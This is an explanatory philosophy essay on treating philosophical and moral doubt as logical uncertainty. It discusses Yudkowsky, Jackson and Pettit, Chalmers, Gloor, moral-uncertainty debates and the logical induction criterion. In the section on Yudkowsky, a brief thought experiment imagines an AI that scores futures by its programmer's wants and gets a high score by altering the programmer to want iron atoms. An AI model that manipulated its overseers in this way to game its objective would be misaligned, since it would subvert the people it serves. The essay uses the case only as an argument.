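# Philosophical questions as logical uncertainty about one's own concepts and values

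## How can someone be uncertain about what already follows from their own beliefs?

Suppose a coin has landed under a cup and nobody has looked at it. Someone has to lift the cup to find out which face is up. This is empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the world that only observation can reduce. Most people also do not know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, but the definition of pi already determines the answer, and anyone with a method for computing pi and enough patience can work it out without further observation. They have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already has, and thinking alone can reduce it.

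Uncertainty about a philosophical question often seems more like uncertainty about a digit one hasn't calculated than about a coin toss. Someone who wonders whether a true belief reached by luck counts as knowledge may know every relevant fact and still be unsure. According to the computation view of philosophy, the answer already follows from the thinker's own concepts, dispositions and values, and philosophical progress means working it out with limited time and memory.

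A concept here is whatever enables a person to sort cases, applying a word such as "knowledge" to some and not to others. A disposition is a tendency to judge or act in a certain way if a given case arose. A verdict is a judgement about a particular case, such as "this is not knowledge" or "this is unfair". A value is something that counts, for that person, for or against an outcome, such as honesty or the relief of pain. The comparison with mathematics rests on the fact that people have dispositions about many cases they have never met, much as the definition of pi fixes digits that nobody has computed.

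### Why standard probability theory has no room for the doubt

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the digit to show that standard probability theory can describe doubt about a coin but not doubt about pi. Their argument needs one rule. If A implies B, then B holds whenever A does, and perhaps in other cases too, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

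In probability theory, a statement cannot be more probable than anything it implies. For ordinary statements this is common sense: a card cannot be more likely to be the ace of spades than to be a spade. Now let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and suppose that it is even. B is then a truth of arithmetic and holds in every possible case, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". By the rule, P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(B), so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain of B. If the digit is odd, the same argument gives B a probability of 0. Either way, the theory does not allow the reasoner to give B a probability of one half, as most people would. This is true whether or not the reasoner has computed the digit.

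Philosophers call this assumption, that a reasoner is certain of every logical truth, logical omniscience. It is hard to drop because the usual defence of the probability laws leads back to it. According to that defence, a person whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets, a "Dutch book", on which she loses money whatever happens. Suppose she sells for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is even. If the digit is even, she loses in every possible case, and a bookmaker who has done the calculation can count on the profit. In a shorter companion paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Only a logically omniscient reasoner would be safe from every such bet, which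 seems a good reason to doubt that rationality requires such safety.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised this difficulty in 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another, which requires P(A) ≤ P(B) only once a person has established that A implies B. Hacking's standard permits doubt about the digit, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it gives no guidance on what probability to assign in the meantime. Their partial answer is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

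### Consequences that are out of reach

Showing that people may doubt what follows from their own beliefs doesn't explain why they have to. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) looks for an explanation in how much computation reasoning takes. He cites a remark by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that bears directly on the computation view: if people were logically omniscient, they could learn nothing by contemplating facts they already knew, and philosophy consists largely of such contemplation.

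Aaronson draws on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. The fastest known method for the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. For a million digits, these rough formulas give a trillion steps for multiplying and a 31-digit number of steps for factoring, even though the factors follow from the number with complete certainty.

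Proof is similar. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel pointed out that a machine could settle whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string of that length. There are about 2ⁿ strings, so for n = 1,000 the search would take far longer than the age of the universe. Gödel asked whether a much faster method might exist. This question is now known as P versus NP and is still open. He wrote that if such a method existed, machines could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, "apart from the postulation of axioms", as he added in a footnote.

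Another of Aaronson's examples comes closer to philosophy. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" also picks out exactly one prime, and a simple program would eventually print it, yet no mathematician would say that it is known. Aaronson's explanation is that there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the record prime, but no provably fast method is known for finding the next one. On the computation view, "the definition that fits all my verdicts about knowledge" may likewise pick out exactly one definition, even if the person who makes those verdicts has no feasible way to find it.

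Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. This explains a puzzle of Stalnaker's. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by rewriting it as 40² − 3², but cannot easily find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers carry the same information. They have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring. But a single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as a question about large numbers in general but trivial as a question about numbers that end in 0. To answer it quickly, a person must have the easy method and also notice that it applies. Much philosophical work plausibly consists of this kind of noticing, and the theory describes what the noticing achieves but not how people do it.

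The mathematical results are also hard to apply here because they describe how the number of steps grows as problems get larger, and a philosophical question has no obvious size. Aaronson faces the same difficulty with chess. The rules of the ordinary game determine the best move in every position, and finding it would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is fixed, so strictly speaking a theory of growth does not apply to it. He judges that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience. The examples do support a more modest claim, that a bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory, can have everything that determines an answer and still be far from finding it, and this is enough for the computation view to get started.

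### Two old puzzles

That possibility greatly weakens an argument in Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates has been asking Meno what virtue is. Meno runs out of answers and asks how Socrates will look for something when he knows nothing of its nature, which of the things he does not know he will look for, and how he will recognise it if he happens to find it. Socrates restates the challenge as a dilemma. A man cannot inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for.

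The dilemma does not apply to factoring. A person who has never thought about 1591 doesn't know its factors, but she knows what she is looking for: two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1591. She can test any candidate by multiplying. The dilemma depends on using "know" both for having the answer and for having a way to test it.

Virtue has no such arithmetical test, so the reply needs a substitute for multiplication, and the dialogue offers a possible one. Shortly before his outburst, Meno defines virtue as the power to procure good things, including gold and silver. Socrates asks whether getting them unjustly would still be virtue, and Meno concedes that perhaps it would not. This verdict counts against his definition. An editor's note in an annotated *Meno* from MIT OpenCourseWare concludes that anyone who can tell instances of a thing from other things must already know what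 it is "in some sense". The note compares this with Aristotle's view that our grasp of the first premises of proof is a kind of capacity. The computation view uses "disposition" to mean a capacity to give verdicts.

Limited computation answers Meno's paradox only for people who already have the concept they are inquiring into. Fordham University's *Meno's Paradox* illustrates the dilemma with a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand angles. Someone with no idea what a chiliagon is cannot tell whether it has a thousand angles or a thousand and one. Thinking harder will not help her, because she has no dispositions about chiliagons to consult.

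The paradox of analysis is an argument that people can learn nothing from a correct analysis of a concept. Philosophers have often tried to analyse a concept by breaking it into simpler ones, as when they say that a brother is a male sibling. Schick, in *Analysis and Analyticity*, quotes C. H. Langford's classic statement of the problem. If "brother" and "male sibling" have the same meaning, the analysis states a bare identity and is trivial; if they differ in meaning, it is wrong. Langford's target was the method of G. E. Moore. *Moore and the Paradox of Analysis* (2009) recounts that Moore admitted in 1942 that he could not solve the puzzle, and suggested only that the analysis must be partly about the words. Schick objects that a German who knows no English can learn the same thing from a translation, which doesn't contain the English words.

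Schick's own solution resembles a small-scale version of the computation view. He proposes that one concept implicitly contains another if anyone who has the first would, on grasping the second, accept that whatever falls under the first also falls under the second. For example, anyone who has the concept of a brother would agree, on considering the concept male, that all brothers are male, even if they had never thought about it before. An analysis can then be correct because it matches what someone was already disposed to accept, and informative because they had not yet accepted it.

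In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer gave a more general answer to the same worry. He held that the truths of logic and mathematics are tautologies, which only record how we have decided to use symbols. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had found it incredible that whole libraries of theorems should be roundabout ways of saying that A is A. Ayer replied that these subjects can surprise us because of "the limitations of our reason". He thought an infinitely powerful intellect would take no interest in mathematics, because it would see at a glance everything that its definitions implied, whereas human beings have to calculate to see even that 91 × 79 = 7189.

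This reply works better for 91 × 79 than for philosophy. Anyone who knows the multiplication tables has a procedure that is sure to reach 7189, but nobody has a comparable procedure for finding the definition of knowledge. Schick lists several possible reasons why good analyses are so hard to find. Our language may be too poor to express what our concepts contain, philosophical terms may be simple and have no parts to discover, their meaning may vary from speaker to speaker, or philosophers may not have been clever enough, which is the only one of these reasons that is a lack of computation.

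Schick's account also leaves out how a person comes to grasp the second concept. It says only that she accepts the connection once she grasps it. Ayer made a similar point about mathematics, writing that a well-chosen definition draws attention to truths that would otherwise have escaped us, and that framing fruitful definitions "may well be regarded as a creative act". A defender of the computation view can answer that finding definitions is also a search, in which a machine lists every definition the existing vocabulary allows and keeps the useful ones, as Gödel's machine lists every possible proof. That seems right in principle for definitions built from existing words, though the search would be hopeless in practice. It is much less clear what the machine should list when the vocabulary itself has to grow.

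### A weak form and a strong form

The computation view therefore has a weak and a strong version. On the weak version, some philosophical questions have answers that already follow from the thinker's concepts, dispositions and values. This is hard to deny. Meno, for example, could have discovered on his own that his definition of virtue conflicted with a judgment he was ready to make. On the strong version, all philosophical questions are like this, so a reasoner with the same concepts and values but unlimited time and memory would have no philosophical doubts left once she knew the relevant facts. The strong version is false if a person's concepts, dispositions and values leave even one philosophical question open, or if answering one requires a concept she does not have and could not build from those she has.

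Ayer held an earlier view similar to the strong form. He took the propositions of philosophy to be "linguistically necessary, and so analytic", true by virtue of the meanings of their terms, as he thought the propositions of mathematics were. On the computation view, the premises also include a person's values and her unspoken tendencies to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of morality applies a similar idea to what people ought to do. Ayer concluded that nothing in the nature of philosophy justifies rival schools, and he thought he had settled their main controversies. But if the premises include each thinker's own values, two people can reason without error and still end up in different schools.

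## Who holds that our concepts and values already contain the answers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, set out his account of morality in a series of essays in 2008. One of them, *Morality as Fixed Computation*, replies to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarized Yudkowsky's position as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky thinks this summary is wrong and uses an imaginary machine to explain why.

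### The two calculators

Suppose someone builds an AI to do whatever its programmer wants. The AI scores each possible future by multiplying how much of a thing exists by how strongly the programmer wants it, so 20 units of something he wants weakly might score 20 points, and 30 units of something he wants strongly might score 60. The easiest way to get a high score is to alter the programmer so that he strongly wants something common and stable, such as iron atoms, and then supply it. Nobody considering that future beforehand would call it good, so being wanted cannot be what makes an outcome right.

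Yudkowsky compares the mistake to a badly designed calculator. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?", but the bad one computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?" Any number the bad calculator displays is correct, whereas the ordinary one is correct only if it displays 5. Yudkowsky holds that people resemble the ordinary calculator. When someone wonders what is right, the word "right" names a question closer to "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?", followed by about a thousand other things. If she were wondering what she will decide, any decision would be correct.

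Because people can't state the question in full, Yudkowsky extends the comparison to an intelligent calculator that can't see its own transistors. Its question is extremely complicated, has no simple approximation, and exists only in its circuits. The calculator could give right or wrong answers without ever being able to print out the question.

Someone who doesn't know a digit of pi can still write down the definition of pi. On Yudkowsky's account, someone who wonders what is fair may have to find the question as well as the answer, and thinking harder may not be enough to find the question. That might also take a psychologist or a brain scanner. Moral doubt would then be partly empirical uncertainty about one's own mind, and only the rest would be logical uncertainty.

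### Why anyone would call morality a computation

Yudkowsky bases his case on three features that moral thought shares with arithmetic: we can reach answers by thinking, we can expect agreement in advance, and we can be wrong.

He illustrates the first with a rectangle of pebbles. Someone counts 19 pebbles along one side and 103 along the other. She doesn't yet know how many there are altogether, but she can go home and work out, without looking at the pebbles again, that there are 1,957. People can also reach moral answers late. A man sees a slave being whipped, and it doesn't occur to him that slavery is wrong. At home, having observed nothing new, he imagines himself in the slave's place and concludes that it is.

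People who think separately about a moral question also seem to agree more often than chance would allow, even when they began unsure. If two calculators have the same circuit diagram, we can predict that they will show the same product without knowing what it is. Yudkowsky takes agreement between people as a similar sign that they are asking the same question. The sign is weaker than in arithmetic, where we can rule out a fault shared by all the calculators by counting pebbles. People who agree about slavery may do so only because they share an upbringing, and we have no comparable way to check their answer.

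People look back on things they once approved of and think they judged wrongly. Similarly, a calculator struck by a cosmic ray might display a wrong answer. Every part of it still obeys the laws of physics, so the answer is wrong only relative to the question its user had in mind. If every actual calculator has a 10% chance of going wrong, none of them can serve as the standard. The standard has to be an ideal process that no physical device carries out perfectly, which is why Yudkowsky also calls morality an "abstracted idealized dynamic".

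He can then distinguish kinds of disagreement. If Bob and Sally disagree about which wire to cut on a bomb, one of them may have misapplied the rules or be wrong about the wiring. They may also be following different rules under the same name, in which case they don't really contradict each other.

Unlike the rules of multiplication, a person's basic values can change through moral argument, and so can her standards for what counts as a moral argument. Yudkowsky answers that morality includes a specification of how it may itself change, much as a constitution includes an amendment procedure. Later generations may rewrite most of the constitution, including the procedure, but each legitimate version comes from the one before by steps which that version allowed. A radical change in someone's values could then be a consequence of the values she started with. This claim requires that rules of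 amendment exist for morality. Yudkowsky doesn't write them out, and on his own account he couldn't. Some of his first readers doubted that the facts about a brain determine a single set of such rules.

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later article on the explanatory website Arbital, restates the view more exactly. On this view, "right" refers, for a given person at a given moment, to a logical constant, a fixed result like the product of 19 and 103. The constant is the result of extending her present way of deciding towards more knowledge, more arguments and a better understanding of herself. Nobody can run this process, so everybody is uncertain about the result.

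Despite their apparent similarity, Yudkowsky's view and Ord's summary differ about someone who takes a pill that makes her approve of murder. On Ord's version, the pill might change what she would attempt if fully informed, and so change what she should do. On Yudkowsky's, her word "right" already referred to a fixed constant before she took the pill. The pill makes her want to do something that isn't right, but it doesn't change what is right, just as a pill that changed her count of the apples on a table wouldn't change how many there were.

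Yudkowsky accepts that moral arguments may not persuade every reasoner. A machine that cares only about making paperclips could be unmoved by them without making a mistake in logic. He also accepts that the identity between rightness and the result of this process is not obvious. G. E. Moore argued that goodness cannot be identical to any such thing, since it always makes sense to ask whether the thing is good. The reply on Arbital is that an identity can hold even if people need long thought to see it, which is close to Schick's answer to the paradox of analysis.

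### Jackson and the maturing of common sense

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson starts from what a whole community believes, whereas Yudkowsky starts from a single mind. Arbital lists Jackson's theory, moral functionalism, as one of the theories closest to Yudkowsky's. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) argue that a moral word gets its meaning from its place in "folk morality", the network of beliefs that ordinary speakers hold about right and wrong. Some of these beliefs lead from plain descriptions to moral ones, such as the belief that killing is typically wrong. Others link moral terms to each other, such as the belief that what is best is always permissible. The rest link moral belief to behaviour, such as the belief that people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

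A technique due to Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis turns this into a definition. Write all of folk morality as one long sentence T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where the Ms are its moral terms. Replace each moral term with a variable. If xᵢ takes the place of "right", then

y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) holds and y has xᵢ.

The right-hand side of the definition contains no moral words. A detective does something similar when she defines "the thief" as whoever took the key and "the accomplice" as whoever drove the thief away, before she can name either. Someone who knew every non-moral fact and had this definition could in principle work out which acts are right without further observation.

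Jackson and Pettit offer as evidence the way people argue about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics object that it can allow punishing the innocent, that it demands too much, and that nobody could live by it. Each objection appeals to some part of folk morality. Utilitarians reply that the conclusion is acceptable after careful reflection, or they explain away the intuition against it. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could do this for every objection, they would have won, and nobody would ask for an experiment as well. Functionalism explains this pattern well, but a philosopher who thought that intuitions were evidence of moral facts independent of our concepts would also expect people to argue this way.

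The definition uses "mature folk morality", the theory on which people would converge after removing the contradictions in current folk morality and the attitudes they rightly come to reject. For example, people's first responses to different trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several, often conflict. In Jackson's version, this maturing is the computation. He and Pettit hope that it leads to one theory but do not claim that it must. It may lead to several consistent theories that agree about a lot, in which case two people who argue about what is "right" may sometimes mean different things by the word.

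The theory also leaves open whether any act is right at all, because there might be no property that fits the role exactly. In that case Jackson and Pettit would relax the role, as scientists did with the word "atom" after discovering that atoms could be split. They describe this as a sensible decision about meaning. The example matters for the computation view because the old concept included the claim that atoms cannot be split, and it is hard to see how dropping that claim, though reasonable, followed from the concept.

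### Chalmers's ideal reasoner

Jackson's definition implies that moral truths follow from non-moral ones. David Chalmers defends a similar claim about truths of every kind. Chalmers (2012), in *Constructing the World*, takes his cue from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature and was therefore uncertain of nothing. Chalmers corrects the idea in several steps and arrives at a thesis he calls A Priori Scrutability:

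There is a compact class of truths C such that, for every truth p, an ideal reasoner could know a priori that if C then p.

"A priori" means justified independently of experience. A class is "compact" if it uses only a limited range of concepts and avoids tricks such as coding the whole state of the world into one number. Chalmers's proposed base, as *Unscrutable Morality* (Hunt 2020) describes it, has four parts: physical truths, truths about what experiences are like, truths that locate the reasoner (such as who she is and what time it is), and a statement that this is everything.

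The "if" in Chalmers's conditional helps defenders of the computation view. C includes everything we could learn by observation, so anyone who still doubts whether p follows from C has only logical uncertainty. Chalmers therefore separates empirical from logical uncertainty more cleanly than Yudkowsky, whose thinkers may not know their own starting point.

His thesis is weaker than it seems, however, because it covers only truths and doesn't imply that every question has an answer. *Getting Moral Truths from Non-Moral Truths* (2010), a blog post, quotes a draft chapter in which Chalmers does not rule out that ideal reasoners who agreed on every non-moral fact might still disagree about morality. If they did, he thinks it would be natural to conclude that neither side was correct and that there were no moral truths for ideal reasoners to miss. He rejects the view that there are moral truths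 which even ideal reflection could not reach, on the ground that the best reason for believing in moral truths is that we seem to know some. Scrutability would therefore still hold if moral questions turned out to have no answers, but the strong form of the computation view would be false.

Two further details of Chalmers's book weaken its support for the strong form. He is willing to add moral principles to the base if morality does not follow from the rest, and the answers would then follow partly from moral premises added for that purpose. Also, when he first explains Laplace's idea, he applies it to any proposition "the demon can entertain", which leaves out anyone in the position of the person with no idea what a chiliagon is. How a limited thinker comes to entertain a proposition is a separate question from whether its truth follows from the base.

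Hunt has two objections to Chalmers's treatment of morality. The first is that Chalmers argues from all non-moral truths, including truths about society and about what people mean, after promising to argue from the smaller four-part base. The second concerns theories on which people learn moral truths through their emotions. Hunt argues that no single reasoner could then learn all of them, because some emotions exclude each other. One can't feel jovial and reverent at the same moment, whereas beliefs about unrelated subjects don't conflict. An ideal reasoner with admirable feelings would also have nothing to repent of, so she would miss whatever a repentant tyrant learns. She might try having the emotions one after another, but Hunt thinks similar conflicts arise over time. His second objection doesn't apply if one rejects emotional theories of moral knowledge. If such a theory is correct,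 some moral inquiry requires having certain experiences, and reasoning alone isn't enough.

### Uncertainty about one's idealized values

Lukas Gloor does not believe in moral truths that hold independently of the speaker. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he asks what someone who shares this view could be uncertain about when she feels unsure what to value. He doesn't think his own past changes of mind were random, and he answers that a person can be right or wrong about her idealized values, meaning what she would value after reflection under specified good conditions or, in his words, if she were "perfectly wise and informed".

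Gloor describes a procedure to make the phrase definite. A person withdraws to a pleasant place, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser. She can question it, talk to simulated philosophers, and run experiments on simulated copies of herself, for instance to see what she would have believed if she had grown up in a poorer family. In the end she, or a copy she trusts, writes down a precise statement of her values. (Paul Christiano's "indirect normativity" is a more formal procedure of this kind.) Nobody can carry out the procedure today, but a person can guess its outcome, much as she could estimate a sum she can't finish. Gloor thinks this is worth doing as long as a clearer view of her values is worth more than the time it takes.

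A person can estimate her idealized values only if there is something to estimate. Gloor contrasts two possibilities. Her idealized values may be there for her to discover, so that open-minded reflection would lead to the same values each time. Or reflection alone might never settle the matter, and she would have to create her values by committing to some. He thinks the truth lies in between and that people underrate the second possibility.

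His main reason is that the person needs opinions about how to reason well before the procedure has produced anything. She must choose between going alone, in which case loneliness may distort her thinking, and bringing friends, who may sway her. She could let the adviser enhance her intelligence, but would then have to decide whether to trust the enhanced version of herself. She must also decide when to stop. If small differences in such choices led to very different values, hers would be "under-defined", meaning that even all the facts about her would not single out one set of values as hers.

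Gloor does not find this alarming. He compares doing good impartially to athletic fitness, which a marathon runner and a sprinter can each pursue in good faith while building different kinds of bodies. A runner who chooses the marathon has neither made an error nor calculated the true meaning of "fitness". On Gloor's account, the computation view fits the values a person would reach through any sensible way of reflecting, and the rest depend on her commitments.

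### If the answers are available, is doubt a fault?

Some moral philosophers conclude that if thought alone can reach moral answers, being morally uncertain is a failure of ideal rationality. Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, contrasts uncertainty about descriptive facts with uncertainty about normative ones, which concern what is good, bad, permissible or forbidden. In his example, a person may not know whether the pills she is about to give a friend with a headache are painkillers or rat poison. Such facts may be out of her reach, and if her ignorance is not her fault, it excuses her. He argues that normative facts, however, are accessible in principle. If people can know them a priori, a perfectly rational person would have no moral uncertainty. Hedden concludes that the reasons for wanting a theory of how to act under descriptive uncertainty do not carry over to moral uncertainty.

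Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, calls philosophers who take this position Excluders. They think that what a person ought to do, given her limited information, depends on her descriptive uncertainty but not on her moral uncertainty. Includers think it depends on both. Some Excluders also argue that a person who hedges between moral theories aims at what is right for the wrong reasons, and some, including Hedden, doubt that anyone can construct a coherent theory of such hedging.

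A case that Robinson adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows what a theory of acting under uncertainty is for. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and a rescuer thinks each shaft equally likely. If she blocks the shaft they are in, all ten live, but if she blocks the other, all ten die. Blocking either one saves 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 miners on average. If she blocks neither, nine will certainly live. She ought to block neither, although she knows that one of the other choices would save all ten.

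In a variant of the case, the rescuer has a complicated duty rota from which anyone could deduce where the miners are, but the deduction takes an hour and the water will arrive in ten minutes. Her uncertainty is now logical, and an ideal reasoner would not have it. She still ought to block neither shaft, because a bounded reasoner needs guidance about what to do before she has found the answer. If moral uncertainty is also uncertainty about logical consequences that a person hasn't had time to work out, we shouldn't ignore it just because an ideally rational person wouldn't have it. An Excluder can still say that moral ignorance deserves blame, but she needs a different reason. The computation view also casts doubt on the premise that moral answers are a priori. Arbital explicitly denies that people have a priori knowledge of the state of mind from which their own moral reasoning starts.

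Robinson discusses a case from William MacAskill and Toby Ord in which Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is in doubt about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. On the Excluders' view, the first doubt may make it wrong for her to eat the chicken, but the second may not. This seems to imply that Sophie should go to some trouble to find out which kind of doubt she has, which MacAskill and Ord find bizarre. Robinson thinks Excluders can hold that what Sophie ought to do depends on her kind of doubt, yet deny that she ought to investigate it. The position is consistent, but Robinson grants that it may leave a morally uncertain person unable to know what she ought to do, which is a real drawback when she has to decide whether to eat the chicken.

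### What each account starts from

Yudkowsky, Jackson and Pettit, Chalmers and Gloor disagree about what a thinker already has and about what would count as working out the rest.

| Author | Starting material | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One person's present way of deciding, much of it hidden from her | Extending it with more knowledge, arguments and self-understanding | What "right" refers to when she uses the word |
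| Jackson and Pettit | The moral beliefs of a community | Removing contradictions and attitudes that people come to reject | One mature folk morality, or several |
| Chalmers | A compact set of truths about the world | A priori reasoning by an ideal intellect | Every truth, including moral truths if there are any |
| Gloor | A person's intuitions and convictions | Reflection in an environment that she partly designs | A set of values, possibly under-defined |

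A mathematician can usually write down her axioms and rules of proof before she begins. Chalmers's version is closest to this, because he starts from a set of statements, although that set describes an entire universe. Yudkowsky starts from a mental process that its owner can't write out. Gloor's thinker has to choose some of the rules as she goes along. Jackson and Pettit start from beliefs that people could put into words, but those beliefs contradict one another, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. A theorem prover given folk morality could therefore prove both that slavery is wrong and that it isn't.

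## How does logical induction put probabilities on unproved statements?

Logical induction starts from a consistent set of axioms and a mechanical way of proving things from them, which Jackson and Pettit's folk morality lacks. Garrabrant and colleagues show how a bounded reasoner could hold sensible probabilities for statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They treat her probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of one half. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at the prices she posts. Her probabilities count as sensible if no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount.

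### Statements, proofs and prices

The statements are sentences in a formal language, which has a fixed vocabulary and a grammar exact enough for a computer to check. Simple sentences form longer ones with "not", "and", "or" and "if". The usual example is the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It can express Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and claims about what a computer program will output. Greek letters such as φ and ψ stand for sentences.

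Proofs come from a deductive process, a list of proved statements that grows from day to day and never loses an entry. Formally, it is a sequence of finite sets that a computer could generate,

D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …,

where Dₙ is the list as it stands on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof at most n characters long. Garrabrant and colleagues also picture a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database, for which philosophy has no obvious counterpart.

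A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, where Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, a fraction between 0 and 1. It is like a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. Each column records what she believes that day, which may not include everything she could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, for example, but they have to count before they can say the same of a long sum of ones.

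To value a share before the statement is settled, the theory uses worlds, each of which assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in the language. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Until a proof about the 87,653rd digit of pi appears, the digit is even in some plausible worlds and odd in others, although one of these groups contradicts the definition of pi. The theory therefore allows doubt about the digit, which standard probability theory rules out. New proofs eliminate worlds.

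### When a trader beats the market

A trader is a betting strategy. For each day n, it uses all the prices up to and including that day's to produce an order Tₙ, which specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Buying three shares of φ at 40 cents and selling two of ψ at 30 cents costs 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 dollars. The seller of a share receives its price now and owes a dollar if the sentence is true. A trader can make money without any model of what the sentences mean. If φ is cheaper than "not not φ", it can buy φ, sell "not not φ" and keep the difference, because the two shares have the same value in every plausible world.

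An efficient trader must compute its order for day n in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit largely for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit on the traders would give a cruder market that takes less time to run.

Now take a trader's total holdings after n days and value them in a world W, counting its cash, adding a dollar for every share it holds in a sentence true in W, and subtracting a dollar for every such share it has sold. Do this for every day n and every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the resulting numbers have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is then short:

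A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 dollars. Every share is then worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, and the market fails the test.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. If "φ or ψ" is then proved, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even if the axioms never settle which one. If the prices never changed, the trader could keep making this profit indefinitely. The criterion therefore restricts a reasoner's beliefs even about questions that her axioms leave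 open.

The logical induction criterion, unlike the older Dutch book standard, allows a reasoner to lose money to better-informed bettors, as long as no bettor with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

### A market in the digits of pi

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the market offers shares on day n in the sentence φₙ, "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The sentence φₙ is short, and a computer with unlimited time would eventually settle it, but not by day n. The example uses such distant digits because a computer can calculate the nth digit of pi in polynomial time. If the shares were in "the nth digit of pi is a 7", some efficient trader would calculate the digit, and the price would go to 0 or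 1.

Suppose that a tenth of these sentences are true, in no pattern that an efficient method could detect, and that the market nevertheless prices φₙ at 30 cents on day n. A trader that sells a share takes 30 cents and has to pay out a dollar one time in ten, so on average it earns

0.30 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.20 dollars a share.

After a thousand settled sales it has taken in 300 dollars, paid out about 100 and kept about 200.

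However, a trader that simply sells one share every day does not exploit the market. The calculations take longer and longer, so unsettled sales pile up. If only three of the sentences have been settled by day 1,000, there may be a plausible world in which the other 997 are all true and the trader has lost 70 cents on each, or about 698 dollars. By day 1,000,000 the possible loss could be near 700,000 dollars, and it can keep growing without limit. A good average doesn't help, because the definition of exploitation takes the worst plausible world into account.

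The remedy is to limit the stakes. The trader sells one share, waits until the sentence is settled, and only then sells another. Finding out whether an old sentence is settled can itself take too long, so on day n the trader spends at most a small, fixed number of steps on each check and treats the sentence as open until a check succeeds. After N sales it has taken in 0.30N dollars, paid out about 0.10N, and might owe one more dollar on the open share. In every plausible world its holdings are then worth at least about

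0.30N − 0.10N − 1 = 0.20N − 1 dollars.

An unlucky run at the start can push this lower, but only by a finite amount, because the frequency of true sentences settles at a tenth. The gains grow without limit as N grows, so the trader exploits the market. The trader may have to wait longer than the age of the universe between sales, but the definition of exploitation has no time limit.

A price of 11 cents would not be safe either, since the trader would still gain about 0.01N − 1 dollars. If the price stayed below 10 cents, another trader could profit by buying. The price of φₙ on day n therefore has to approach 0.10. In general, for a sequence of sentences that is pseudorandom with frequency p,

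Pₙ(φₙ) − p → 0 as n grows.

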